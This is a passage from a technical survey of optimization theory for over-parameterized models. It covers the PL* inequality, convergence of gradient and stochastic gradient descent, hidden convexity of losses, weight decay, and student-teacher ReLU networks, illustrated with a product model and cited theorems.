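Suppose that the loss is β-smooth and satisfies PL*, and that the step size η is at most 1/β. Smoothness gives the first inequality below and PL* gives the second:

L(wₜ₊₁) ≤ L(wₜ) − (η/2)‖∇L(wₜ)‖²
≤ (1 − ημ)L(wₜ).

With η = 1/β, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − μ/β. The ratio β/μ replaces the condition number used for strongly convex functions. In the product example, K stays above 2.35 along the path, so each step of size 0.2 is guaranteed to remove at least 47% of the loss, and the actual steps remove more.

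This proof uses PL* at every iterate, which would be little help if the iterates could wander anywhere. They cannot, because the steps shrink fast enough for their total length to be finite. Let Lip(F) be the Lipschitz constant of F, the largest factor by which the model can magnify a change in its parameters. It bounds the norm of J, so the length of step t is

η‖Jᵀrₜ‖ ≤ η·Lip(F)·‖rₜ‖ ≤ η·Lip(F)·(1 − ημ)^(t/2)·‖r₀‖.

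The exponent is t/2 because the loss is half the square of the residual. These bounds form a geometric series with ratio √(1 − ημ), which is at most 1 − ημ/2, so the powers add up to at most 2/(ημ). The step size cancels, and the whole path has length at most

R = 2·Lip(F)·‖F(w₀) − y‖/μ.

PL* therefore has to hold only in the ball of radius R around the starting point. The bound on the first t steps uses the inequality only at points already shown to lie in that ball, so the argument is not circular.

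The same bound proves that the equations have a solution, so this does not need to be assumed. The step lengths have a finite sum, so the iterates converge to a point in the ball. The loss is continuous and tends to zero along the iterates, so it is zero at that point, which means the point fits the data exactly.

Liu and colleagues state both conclusions as one theorem, for step sizes up to 1/(Lip(F)² + β_F‖r₀‖), where β_F bounds how quickly J changes. The two terms in the denominator bound the two parts of the Hessian. Their proof follows Polyak's, which already required the inequality only in a ball of radius order 1/μ.

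The radius R is a conservative estimate. In the product model, the norm of J at w is the distance of w from the origin, which is 1.80 at (1.5, 1). In a ball of radius R around this point, μ is (1.80 − R)² and Lip(F) is 1.80 + R. A larger ball lowers μ and raises Lip(F), which increases the radius the theorem requires, and no choice of R is large enough. The theorem applies to the run in the table only from step 2, when the residual has dropped to 0.09 and a ball of radius 0.2 is large enough.

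Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, gives a sharper bound. Along the flow, the length of the residual decreases at the rate ‖∇L‖²/‖r‖, while the parameters move at speed ‖∇L‖. The residual therefore shrinks by ‖∇L‖/‖r‖ per unit of distance, which is at least √μ under PL*, so the path cannot be longer than ‖r₀‖/√μ. This bound does cover the starting point (1.5, 1). In a ball of radius 0.35, √μ is 1.45, and 0.5/1.45 is just under 0.35, so there must be a solution within 0.35 of the start. The outputs change by at most Lip(F) per unit of distance, so no solution can be closer than ‖r₀‖/Lip(F), which is about 0.23 here. The nearest solution is 0.299 away.

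Gradient descent from (1.5, 1) takes almost the shortest possible route to the solution set, travelling 0.300 and ending near (1.339, 0.747). In linear regression, gradient descent converges linearly, reaches the solution closest to its starting point, and takes a nearly direct path there. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves approximate versions of all three properties for a broad class of nonlinear models, using a local inequality of the same kind as PL*.

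### Stochastic gradient descent

A stochastic step may go in a poor direction for the examples outside its batch, and this noise generally prevents convergence at a fixed step size. Karimi and colleagues showed that under the PL condition, with noise of constant strength, the loss falls at a linear rate to a level proportional to the step size and then stalls. A shrinking step size avoids the stall, but the error after N steps then decreases only in proportion to 1/N.

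Interpolation changes this, because the total loss L is the sum of the losses ℓᵢ on individual examples, and every ℓᵢ is zero at an exact fit. If ℓᵢ is nonnegative and has curvature at most β, then ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² ≤ 2βℓᵢ, so each example's gradient goes to zero as its loss does. The gradient noise therefore vanishes at the solution even if the step size doesn't shrink, which Belkin describes as automatic variance reduction.

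The theorem of Liu and colleagues for this case assumes that each ℓᵢ is β-smooth and that L satisfies PL* in a ball of radius

2n√(2βL(w₀))/(μδ),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, stochastic gradient descent with batches of s examples and a sufficiently small step size η converges to a solution inside the ball. The expected loss after t steps is at most (1 − μsη/n)ᵗ L(w₀), provided that the average counts only runs that have stayed in the ball.

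The δ in the radius comes from Markov's inequality. The proof bounds the expected length of the path by 2n√(2βL(w₀))/μ. A nonnegative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so a ball with radius 1/δ times this bound contains the whole path with probability at least 1 − δ.

This requirement is much stronger than the one for full gradient descent. The radius is larger by a factor of at least √n/δ, which is 1,000 for 10,000 constraints and a failure probability of 10%. The permitted step size is also very small, at most μ/(n²β²) for batches of one example. Belkin acknowledges that the available bounds under PL* are not tight in the step size and do not show the advantage that stochastic methods have in practice. The theorem shows that a stochastic method can converge linearly at a fixed step size despite the noise, but it does not give a realistic estimate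 of the speed.

### Where the tangent kernel is singular

The argument so far requires a region in which λ_min(K) stays away from zero. Liu and colleagues argue, by counting dimensions, that such regions make up most of parameter space once p > n. K is singular exactly when the n rows of J are linearly dependent. If the first n − 1 rows are independent, they span a space of dimension n − 1. The last row has p entries, so it must satisfy p − (n − 1) independent conditions to lie in that space. The singular set therefore has codimension p − n + 1, meaning its dimension is that much less than p.

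With n = 100 and p = 1,000, the codimension is 901. In the product model it is 2, so the singular set in the plane should consist of isolated points, and indeed K = w₁² + w₂² vanishes only at the origin. When p = n, the codimension is 1, and the singular set is a surface that can divide the parameter space into regions. A path from a random starting point to a solution may then have to cross it. Each additional parameter raises the codimension by 1, which makes the singular set easier to avoid.

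A random matrix illustrates how conditioning improves as p grows relative to n. Liu and colleagues cite a bound for the case where the entries of J are independent Gaussian numbers. The expected logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of K is then below 2 log(p/(p − n + 1)) + 5. For p = 1,000, the bound is 18.8 when n = 1,000 and 5.2 when n = 100, which correspond to ratios of roughly 150 million and 180.

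Even a single singular point can slow or stop training. Gradient descent on the product model from (1, −1) moves along the line w₂ = −w₁ into the origin, where the gradient is zero and the loss is ½. From (1, −0.99), it slows down near the origin, with a loss near ½, before moving away. It needs about thirty steps to bring the loss down to 0.02, which took one step from (1.5, 1). Only starting points on that line fail to reach a solution, but those near it are also delayed.

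The count is a heuristic, because J is the derivative of a particular model and need not behave like a generic matrix. ReLU networks are an exception. If every hidden unit of a one-hidden-layer network is inactive on some training example, and the output has no bias term, small changes to the weights leave the output on that example at zero. The corresponding row of J is then zero on an open region, so the singular set there has codimension zero. With symmetric random weights and no biases, the probability that all h hidden units are inactive on a given example is 2⁻ʰ, which quickly becomes negligible as h grows. Liu and colleagues assume smooth nonlinearities in their proofs but expect the results to extend to ReLU.

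The convergence theorem also requires more than a thin singular set. λ_min(K) must exceed μ throughout a ball of radius R, and the dimension count does not determine how large such balls are. To obtain a large enough ball, Liu and colleagues use wide networks, whose tangent kernel barely changes within a fixed distance of a random initialization. *Large-Time Analysis of the Langevin Dynamics for Energies Fulfilling Polyak-Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2025) uses the same local inequality to study gradient descent with added random noise.

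### Convexity depends on the coordinates

Belkin's remaining argument is that the gradient inequality reflects the problem itself, while convexity depends partly on the choice of parameterization. The product model illustrates this. Positive weights can be written as w₁ = eᵘ and w₂ = eᵛ. The loss then becomes ½(eᵘ⁺ᵛ − 1)², the hyperbola of solutions becomes the straight line u + v = 0, and the loss is convex wherever the output exceeds ½. This change of parameters restores local convexity without changing which outputs the model can represent.

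Such a change has a simpler effect on the gradient, which the chain rule multiplies by the Jacobian of the transformation. If the Jacobian has a bounded inverse on the region in question, a gradient bounded below in one set of coordinates is also bounded below in the other, so PL* holds in both. Liu and colleagues prove the same for invertible transformations of the model's outputs. PL* can also be defined on curved parameter spaces, since it requires only a gradient.

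Changing coordinates preserves the existence of a positive μ but can change its size. At the solution (10, 0.1), K is about 100 in the original coordinates and 2 in the logarithmic ones. The path of gradient descent also changes. PL* is therefore more robust to a change of coordinates than convexity is, but a poor choice of parameters can still make training slow.

### The size of μ

The most practical objection to this approach is that if the constant μ is tiny, linear convergence may be slower over any realistic number of steps than the 1/N rate that convexity guarantees. When β/μ is 100 million, the bound guarantees only a 1% reduction of the loss after a million steps. Francis Bach, an optimization researcher, raised this objection when Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt first presented their work in 2015. Karimi and colleagues list it among the main criticisms of the PL condition, along with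 the difficulty of verifying the condition for a given function. A small μ also enlarges the ball in which PL* has to hold.

Much of the later work finds lower bounds on μ for particular models. *Taming the Loss Landscape of PINNs with Noisy Feynman-Kac Supervision* (2026) does this for physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation at a set of sample points. When the equation is the only training signal, μ shrinks as a power of the number of points, so the condition number grows as the same power. Adding noisy estimates of the solution as supervision gives an explicit lower bound on μ that holds with high probability. For transformers, *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) proves that gradient flow converges linearly as long as the tangent kernels of the attention layers stay well-conditioned, which is still difficult to guarantee.

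The inequality can also hold without great width. *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks* (Chatterjee, 2022) gives a local PL criterion and verifies it for networks of fixed width and depth with smooth, strictly increasing nonlinearities. The input vectors must be linearly independent, so there can be no more examples than input features. The proof also uses a special initialization, with first-layer weights of zero, positive weights in the hidden layers and large ones in the output layer. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition* (2023) extends the result to stochastic gradient descent under an additional assumption about the landscape, and guarantees convergence with positive probability.

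## The view that convexity survives in another form

The loss of an over-parameterized model is not convex on any ball around a typical exact solution, but this failure is mild because it affects only directions along the solution set, where the loss hardly changes, and fades as the residual shrinks. In the perpendicular directions the loss still curves strictly upward. Recent theorems also show that the PL condition, which Liu and colleagues propose as a replacement for convexity, itself implies a kind of convexity.

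### Strong curvature across the solution set

In *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, Rebjock and Boumal (2024) prove that four properties a function can have near a local minimum are equivalent if the function has continuous second derivatives. Three are local versions of the PL condition, the error bound and quadratic growth. Under the fourth, the Morse-Bott property, the minima form a smooth surface and the Hessian is zero only in directions tangent to it, so the function curves upward in every perpendicular direction. The same constant μ works for all four, up to an arbitrarily small loss, although the neighbourhood where they hold may have to shrink.

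For the square loss, at an exact solution where J has full row rank, the n positive eigenvalues of the Hessian, JᵀJ, are also the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel K. The smallest perpendicular curvature is therefore λ_min(K), which also bounds the gradient in the PL* condition. In the product model at (1, 1), this value is 2.

The equivalence is surprising because quadratic growth is weaker than the PL condition in general. For example, 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|) never falls below x², yet it has other local minima arbitrarily close to the one at zero. The theorem does not apply to this function because its second derivative is unbounded near zero. The restricted secant inequality is also equivalent to the other four properties near a minimum, so a small gradient descent step always moves towards the nearest solution when it starts close enough to a well-behaved one. The "toilet flush" function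 can violate this only because its second derivatives have no limit at the origin.

### Why the minima form a smooth surface

The Morse-Bott property requires the minima to form a smooth surface. The PL condition has no explicit requirement about their shape, but Rebjock and Boumal derive the smooth surface from the PL inequality in three steps.

Suppose the Hessian at a minimum has an eigenvalue c > 0. Moving a small distance t along its eigenvector raises the loss by about ½ct² and produces a gradient of length about ct. The PL condition then requires ½c²t² ≥ μ·½ct², so c ≥ μ. Every eigenvalue at a minimum is therefore either zero or at least μ.

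Second, eigenvalues vary continuously and cannot jump across this gap, so all nearby minima have the same number d of positive eigenvalues. The set of minima therefore cannot cross itself. If it consisted of two perpendicular lines in the plane, the Hessian would be zero at the crossing point, because the gradient is zero along both lines. But one eigenvalue would have to be at least μ everywhere else on the lines, which would contradict continuity. The product model with target 0 has this shape. At (ε, 0), the only positive eigenvalue of its Hessian is ε², so no positive μ works near the origin.

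By the implicit function theorem, the points near a minimum where the gradient has no component along that minimum's d curved directions form a smooth surface of dimension p − d. This surface contains all nearby minima. Near the minimum, the rest of the gradient is negligible compared with the whole, so if the d components vanish, the whole gradient must vanish too. The PL condition then makes every nearby point on the surface a minimum, so the surface and the set of minima coincide there.

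Continuous second derivatives are essential here too. The function x²y²/(x² + y²) satisfies the PL condition, and its first derivatives are continuous but its second derivatives are not, and its minima form a cross. ReLU networks have kinks, so the theorem covers them only where the loss is smooth.

### What a global inequality rules out

Requiring the PL condition on the whole parameter space has much stronger consequences. The survey *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes* (2026) refers to "substantial geometric restrictions" on smooth functions that satisfy it.

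Ben Nejma (2025), in *Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality is essentially no more general than strong convexity*, proves that a function satisfying the PL condition everywhere has only one minimizer, and is strongly convex near it, if its second derivatives are continuous and its minimizers form a bounded set. Criscitiello, Rebjock and Boumal had proved this earlier in a blog post, as Ben Nejma acknowledges.

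The proof uses gradient flow from every point of the space at once. Each path has finite length and ends at a minimizer, and the endpoint depends continuously on the start. The flow therefore shrinks the whole space continuously onto the set of minimizers. Euclidean space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point within itself, so the set of minimizers is contractible too. The set is also a smooth surface without an edge. A bounded surface like this, such as a circle or a sphere, is not contractible unless it is a single point.

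Two examples show what this excludes. The loss ½(w₁² + w₂² − 1)² has the unit circle as its solution set. The circle is bounded and contains more than one point, so the PL condition must fail somewhere. It fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. The condition must also fail for the product model, because its solution set is a hyperbola with two branches and a connected space cannot shrink continuously onto two separate pieces. It again fails at the origin.

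The failure can occur without a bad stationary point. *Smooth, globally Polyak–Łojasiewicz functions are nonlinear least-squares* (Boumal, Criscitiello and Rebjock, 2026) gives the example (x²y − x − 1)² + (x² − 1)², which has two minimizers, (−1, 0) and (1, 2), and no other stationary points. The gradient must therefore become arbitrarily small relative to the loss, which can happen only far from the origin.

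Ben Nejma's title sounds stronger than the theorem. "Essentially" refers to the topology of the function's level sets, not to how easy the function is to optimize. Past the interpolation threshold, the solution set normally has positive dimension, so the theorem cannot imply strong convexity there. It does imply that if the PL condition held everywhere, the solution set would be unbounded. An unbounded set can still be curved. For any smooth g, the function (y − g(x))² satisfies the condition, and its minimizers form the graph of g. Karimi and colleagues include an example by Gabriel Peyré with a bounded, curved valley of minimizers, but the function's second derivatives jump at the ends of the valley.

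Boumal and colleagues extend the analysis to unbounded solution sets, assuming that the function f has derivatives of every order. If f satisfies the PL condition everywhere, then

f(w) = f* + ‖φ(w)‖²,

where f* is the lowest value and φ is a smooth map whose Jacobian has full row rank at every point. A square training loss is a sum of squares from the start, so for such a loss the new information lies in the rank of the Jacobian and the shape of the solution set. The set must be connected, contractible and a smooth surface without an edge. This excludes spheres and cylinders, which are not contractible, and closed balls, which have an edge. A knotted line in three-dimensional space is contractible, but the theorem excludes that too.

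The construction again uses gradient flow. All points whose flow ends at the same solution form a sheet that meets the solution set only at that solution. On each sheet f has a single minimizer, and a smooth deformation turns f into a squared distance from that minimizer. Boumal and colleagues then show how to slide one sheet onto another without changing the value of f, so that the deformations fit together. Each point gets two kinds of coordinates, the solution at which its flow ends and its position on the sheet, and f depends only on the position.

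If the solution set is diffeomorphic to Euclidean space, these coordinates turn f into a convex quadratic with a flat set of minimizers, like the loss of an over-parameterized linear model. This condition always holds when the solution set has dimension at most two. From dimension three onwards there are exceptions, such as the Whitehead manifold, which is contractible but not diffeomorphic to Euclidean space. Adding one dummy parameter that has no effect on the loss removes the obstruction.

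Even in the exceptional cases, f is geodesically convex under a suitable metric, meaning that it is convex along every geodesic. A metric is a rule for measuring lengths at each point, and geodesics are the curves that correspond to straight lines under that rule.

Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, weakens the global PL condition by letting the constant μ depend on the height of the loss. For every level ρ, there must be a positive constant that works wherever f − f* ≤ ρ. With a single constant, the condition requires the gradient to grow without limit as the loss does, which excludes even simple logistic regression. For example, with one parameter k and two training examples, the loss can be log(1 + eᵏ) + log(1 + e⁻²ᵏ), which tends to infinity in both directions while its slope never exceeds 2 in size.

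All the conclusions about the shape of the solution set still hold, and the convex coordinates and the metric still exist, because an increasing function can rescale the loss so that it satisfies the full PL condition. Rescaling does not move the minimizers or change the paths of gradient flow. The main difference is that quadratic growth now holds only near the solutions. Sontag also shows that requiring the inequality only at low levels of the loss would not be enough.

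Neither version of the hypothesis holds for a typical neural network on its whole parameter space, because its loss has stationary points that are not global minima. Restricting to a region near the solutions does not always help. For example, the squared distance to a sphere satisfies the PL condition near the sphere, but the sphere is neither a point nor contractible. Ben Nejma's theorem still holds on a smaller region if the region is contractible and gradient flow never leaves it.

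### Convexity in other coordinates

Near a single solution, the loss is convex in suitable coordinates, without any global assumption. If J has full row rank at the solution, the n outputs can serve as n of the p coordinates, and the loss is half the squared distance between the outputs and the targets.

In the product model with w₁ and w₂ positive, suitable coordinates are

u = w₁w₂ and v = ½ ln(w₁/w₂).

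Every pair (u, v) with u > 0 corresponds to exactly one pair of positive weights, w₁ = √u·eᵛ and w₂ = √u·e⁻ᵛ. In these coordinates the loss is ½(u − 1)², which is convex over the whole region of positive weights. In the logarithmic coordinates used earlier, the loss was convex only where the output exceeds ½.

The solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) now have u = 1 and v = ±0.69, and the straight segment between them runs along the hyperbola. Its midpoint corresponds to (1, 1) in the original weights, which is another exact solution, unlike the ordinary midpoint (1.25, 1.25).

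The main objection is that gradient descent also depends on the coordinates. In the new coordinates, the gradient is (u − 1, 0), so gradient descent changes only the output and keeps the ratio w₁/w₂ fixed. With small steps, it converges from (1.5, 1) to about (1.22, 0.82). Gradient flow on the original weights keeps w₁² − w₂² fixed instead, so from the same point it converges to a different solution, about (1.34, 0.74).

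The speeds also differ. In the new coordinates, gradient flow reduces the residual at the same relative rate everywhere. On the original weights the rate is K, which grows without limit along the hyperbola and is close to zero near the origin. The formula ½(u − 1)² omits these differences, but a lower bound on K captures them, and the PL* condition requires exactly such a bound. To predict how fast ordinary gradient descent will run, we therefore need the information in PL* as well as hidden convexity.

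In practice, the convenient coordinates are usually unknown in advance. Boumal and colleagues label each point by the solution that gradient flow reaches from it, so computing their coordinates requires solving the problem first. The metric that makes the loss convex also depends on the loss itself, as Sontag emphasizes. Using the outputs as coordinates is more practical. Moving the outputs straight towards their targets gives the update −ηJᵀK⁻¹r, a form of the Gauss-Newton method, but each step requires solving a linear system of n equations, which takes a lot of computation for a large training set.

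A convex reformulation can be useful even if its explicit form is unknown. Boumal and colleagues cite work by Fatkhullin and co-authors, who proved global convergence guarantees for first-order methods assuming only that such a reformulation exists. The coordinates of Boumal and colleagues stretch distances in perpendicular directions at the solutions by factors between √(μ/2) and √(β/2), if the gradient is β-Lipschitz there. Controlling the distortion away from the solutions remains an open problem, and Boumal and colleagues expect progress on it to matter for the analysis of algorithms.

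### How negative the curvature can be

The remaining non-convexity in the original coordinates has a simple bound. Only the residual term of the Hessian, Σᵢ rᵢHᵢ, can contribute negative curvature, so the smallest eigenvalue satisfies

λ_min(∇²L) ≥ −Σᵢ |rᵢ|·‖Hᵢ‖ ≥ −B√(2L), where B² = Σᵢ ‖Hᵢ‖²

and ‖Hᵢ‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the i-th output's Hessian. If B stays bounded, reducing the loss by a factor of 100 reduces the permitted negative curvature by a factor of 10. The positive curvature across the solution set does not shrink along with it.

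In the product model B = 1, so the smallest eigenvalue can't fall below minus the absolute residual. This bound is nearly exact. At (1.5, 1) the bound is −0.5 and the eigenvalue is −0.47. At (1.1, 1) both are −0.10 to two decimal places.

The gradient also hardly points in the negatively curved direction. Rebjock and Boumal prove that near a minimum where the PL condition holds, the part of the gradient outside the strongly curved directions is at most proportional to the square of the gradient's length, provided the Hessian changes at a bounded rate. The component along the negative eigenvector is 4.6% of the gradient's length at (1.5, 1) and 0.4% at (1.1, 1). At the second point, the curvature along the gradient is 2.3, so the function looks strongly convex along a gradient step. Some critics call PL functions "basically" strongly convex, and Karimi and colleagues similarly concede that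 these functions do behave that way along gradient trajectories. This may help explain why convex theory can predict the effects of learning-rate schedules in practice.

The bound is informative only when B√(2L) is small. It allows substantial negative curvature early in training, when residuals are large, or in a network whose outputs bend sharply. It also concerns only the second derivatives. Near a solution where J loses rank, negative curvature can vanish while the loss still lacks strong positive curvature across the solution set.

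### Weight decay

Many practitioners add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, which pulls the weights towards zero. This penalty, called weight decay, adds λ to every eigenvalue of the Hessian and can restore local strong convexity. For the product model, the penalized loss is

½(w₁w₂ − 1)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²).

For 0 < λ < 1, two isolated minima replace the hyperbola of solutions, at w₁ = w₂ = ±√(1 − λ). The Hessian at each minimum has ones on the diagonal and 1 − 2λ off it, so its eigenvalues are 2 − 2λ and 2λ. Both are positive, so the classical local theory applies again.

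The restored convexity is weak when λ is small. The condition number is (1 − λ)/λ, which is 99 for λ = 0.01 and 9,999 for λ = 0.0001. The convex region is also small. Outward from the positive minimum along the line w₁ = w₂, the smaller eigenvalue is 1 + λ − w₁². It reaches zero at w₁ = √(1 + λ), only about 1.4λ from the minimum, or 0.014 when λ = 0.01. The model also no longer fits its data exactly, because its output at the minimum is 1 − λ instead of 1.

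In a slightly larger model, weight decay does not restore local convexity. Give the linear network two hidden units, with incoming weights a = (a₁, a₂) and outgoing weights b = (b₁, b₂), so that its output is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Rotating a and b by the same angle changes neither the output nor the penalty. The minimizers of the penalized loss are the points where a = b and ‖a‖² = 1 − λ, and they form a circle. No arc of a circle is a convex set, so the penalized loss is not convex on any ball around a minimizer. Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale a hidden unit, but it leaves any continuous symmetry that preserves the length of the weight vector.

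### Nearly straight paths between minima

If a loss is convex, every point on the segment between two minimizers is also a minimizer. The minimizers of the product model form a hyperbola, which contains no straight segments. Additional width changes this, as the same two-unit linear network shows when trained without weight decay.

Take the solutions (2, ½) and (½, 2) of the product model and leave the second unit idle in both. In the larger network, the first has a = (2, 0) and b = (½, 0), and the second has a = (½, 0) and b = (2, 0). The direct segment between them still passes through a loss of 0.16. But both connect by straight segments of exact solutions to a third solution, a = b = (0.8, 0.6). On the way there from the first solution, after a fraction t of the segment, the output is

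(2 − 1.2t)(0.5 + 0.3t) + 0.36t² = 1.

The first unit's contribution falls by 0.36t², and the second unit makes up the difference. The route has length 3, compared with a direct distance of 2.12.

The detour can be much shorter, relative to the distance between the solutions, when they spread their weights over many units. For two random solutions with 100 hidden units and weights of typical size 1, a two-segment route can be only about 3% longer than the direct line. The same third solution can also connect more than two others. A segment from a solution (a, b) to a central solution (a*, b*) consists of exact solutions whenever a*·b + a·b* = 2, which is a single linear condition on the centre. If the network has more hidden units than solutions to connect, and these conditions are independent, a common centre exists.

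Lin, Li and Wu (2024) showed in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* that this pattern holds more widely. They proved that two straight segments can connect typical minima without any rise in the loss, both in linear networks and in ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a similar network. The route is only slightly longer than the direct distance, which they take as a sign that the landscape is nearly convex in a certain sense. They also proved that straight segments can connect a finite number of typical minima to a single shared centre. Their experiments on handwritten digits and small colour photographs supported both results.

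This kind of near-convexity concerns large distances and does not restore convexity on small balls. In the two-unit network, the solution set is curved around every point, even though it contains straight segments. A short route between two minima also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach either from a random start.

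## The view that the gradient inequality also fails near many solutions

Near a solution, the PL condition requires the loss to rise at least quadratically in every direction that leaves the solution set. A network with spare neurons can have solutions where the loss rises more slowly in some directions. Both convexity and the PL condition then fail, and gradient descent can converge more slowly than linearly. The clearest example is a network trained to match the outputs of a smaller network of the same kind.

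### A student with more neurons than its teacher

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied a "teacher" network with k hidden neurons and a "student" network with h. Each network adds up the outputs of its ReLU neurons:

f(x) = Σᵢ max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩).

Training adjusts only the student's weight vectors wᵢ, and every outgoing weight stays at 1. The inputs have d ≥ k independent Gaussian features. The teacher's weight vectors v₁, …, v_k are perpendicular unit vectors. The loss is half the squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs, averaged over the input distribution. Averaging smooths out the kinks, so the loss has continuous second derivatives wherever no wᵢ is zero.

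The student matches the teacher if and only if each student neuron is a nonnegative multiple of one teacher neuron and the coefficients for each teacher neuron add up to 1. With h = k there are k! isolated solutions, one for each way of pairing the neurons. At each solution, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), about 0.09, so the loss is strongly convex nearby.

With even one extra neuron, the solutions form continuous families, because two student neurons can share a teacher neuron v as αv and (1 − α)v for any α between 0 and 1. Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a solution where all neurons are nonzero. The PL condition also fails there, and so does one-point strong convexity, which requires

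⟨∇L(w), w − w*⟩ ≥ λ‖w − w*‖² for some λ > 0.

One-point strong convexity fails on a full ball around w* if the ball contains other solutions, because the gradient is zero there. To exclude those solutions, Safran and colleagues let each neuron move only perpendicular to its own weight vector, but both conditions still fail.

### Two neurons that move in opposite directions

Suppose the teacher has a single neuron v and the student has two neurons, both equal to ½v. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and move the student to

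w₁ = ½v + εu and w₂ = ½v − εu.

The sum of the two weight vectors is still v. On an input that activates both neurons, the student's output is therefore ⟨v, x⟩, the same as the teacher's. On an input that activates neither, both networks output zero. The outputs differ only on inputs that activate exactly one student neuron. These inputs lie in a thin wedge around the plane ⟨v, x⟩ = 0 and make up a fraction of about 4ε/π of the total. The errors on them are of order ε, so the loss is of order ε² × ε = ε³. Working out the Gaussian average for small ε gives

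L ≈ 4ε³/(3π) and ½‖∇L‖² ≈ 4ε⁴/π².

The ratio of the second quantity to the first is about 3ε/π, which is 0.095 for ε = 0.1 and 0.0095 for ε = 0.01. No positive μ stays below this ratio for every ε, so the PL condition fails. By comparison, moving a student's only neuron by εu would raise the loss by about ε²/4, which is the usual quadratic growth.

The proof by Safran and colleagues gives the loss at this point as order ε, but their formula for it simplifies to order ε³. The theorem still holds because the squared gradient is of order ε⁴, which is smaller than ε³.

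The failure occurs because both neurons respond identically to every input at the solution. Moving them by u and −u therefore has no first-order effect on the output, for any u. This makes the Hessian zero in d such directions, but only the one with u parallel to v stays in the solution set. The loss lacks strict curvature in the other d − 1, which violates the Morse-Bott property.

Moving the two neurons in opposite directions also explains the loss of convexity. If both neurons are first tilted by the same small amount, to ½(v + εu), the student's output near its kink is too low on some inputs and correct on the others. Spreading the neurons slightly apart can only raise the output there, so it reduces the loss. The Hessian's curvature in that direction is about −2ε/π, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so convexity fails arbitrarily close to the solution.

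### How common the bad directions are

Safran and colleagues also showed that one-point strong convexity survives in most directions. Let the student have m copies of vᵢ/m for each teacher neuron, and move each neuron by at most ε, perpendicular to its weight vector. Write gᵢ for the sum of the displacements of the neurons that share vᵢ, and g for the sum of all displacements. The curvature of the loss along the whole displacement (not divided by its squared length) is at least

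¼(‖g‖² + (1 − 2/π) Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖²),

up to an error of order ε^2.5. The main term vanishes only if the displacements cancel within every group. For independent random displacements, ‖g‖² and Σᵢ‖gᵢ‖² both equal the total squared length on average. The curvature per unit of squared length is then about 0.34, regardless of m.

But gradient descent removes the strongly curved part of the displacement first, leaving the part that cancels, so it does not keep moving in a random direction. Bad directions can therefore be rare and still determine the final speed.

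To get past them, Safran and colleagues add noise at each step by moving all neurons by the same small random vector. Their convergence theorem assumes that the curvature towards a particular minimum w* is at least λ‖g‖² throughout an ordinary neighbourhood of w*. Numerical checks support this assumption for the student network, but it remains a conjecture because the proven bound has an error term of unknown sign and covers only perpendicular displacements. Under this assumption, training that starts near w* brings the squared distance to w* below δ, with high probability if d is large. The required number of steps grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁴, so this is not linear convergence.

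The assumption is too weak for that conclusion. The loss (λ/2)‖g‖² satisfies it, but the gradient and the noise are the same for every neuron, so the differences between neurons never change. If two neurons start at displacements a and −a from w*, they can never both reach w*. This starting point already has zero loss, so a weaker theorem about the loss might still hold.

### What extra neurons do to bad minima

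Extra neurons make the good minima worse, but they help training avoid bad ones. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each combination of k and h up to 20. Whenever a run stopped at a positive loss, they used exact arithmetic to bound the gradient, the Hessian and the third derivatives to prove that a local minimum lay within two millionths of the stopping point. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended at such a minimum.

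| Teacher neurons k | h = k | h = k + 1 | h = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

One extra neuron helped less as the networks grew, so two may not be enough beyond the sizes tested.

Splitting a neuron helps explain the improvement. Replacing a neuron w at a bad minimum with two neurons, αw and (1 − α)w, leaves the output and loss unchanged and the gradient at zero. If the two copies then move in opposite directions, their first-order effects cancel, so JᵀJ contributes no curvature and only the residual term of the Hessian remains. That term is zero at an exact solution, which is why the loss is too flat there. At a bad minimum, the residuals are not zero and the term can have a negative eigenvalue, in which case the split point is a saddle that gradient descent can escape.

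Safran and colleagues proved that at least one neuron has this property if h ≤ k and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They then ran gradient descent at least 500 times for each value of h = k from 6 to 100. Every bad minimum they found met the length condition, and splitting any of its neurons would have produced a saddle.

The theorem does not rule out new bad minima in the larger network, and the table shows that some exist when h = k + 1. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) shows that adding two neurons eliminates several infinite families of bad minima, which it classifies by their symmetry, without creating new ones. For one family, a single neuron is enough.

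### Why counting parameters does not settle the matter

These results are consistent with the argument of Liu and colleagues that PL* holds in most of parameter space once p > n, because they concern a case where p < n. In the student-teacher literature, "over-parameterized" means that the student has more neurons than the teacher. The population loss averages over all possible inputs and imposes a constraint for each one, so n is infinite while p = hd is finite. The tangent kernel is therefore singular, as it is for any model with p < n, however many neurons the student has.

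The student with h = k faces the same constraints and still satisfies the PL condition near its solutions, so an infinite n cannot fully explain the failure. The difference lies in the rank of J. Rebjock and Boumal note that a nonlinear least-squares loss has the Morse-Bott property near its exact solutions if the rank of J is constant around them. With h = k, the rank is kd at a solution and stays there nearby. With a spare neuron, the rank is also kd at a solution where all neurons are nonzero, but it rises as soon as two parallel neurons separate. If p > n and J has full row rank, the rank is already at its maximum and cannot rise nearby, which is how extra parameters preserve the PL condition when the training set is finite.

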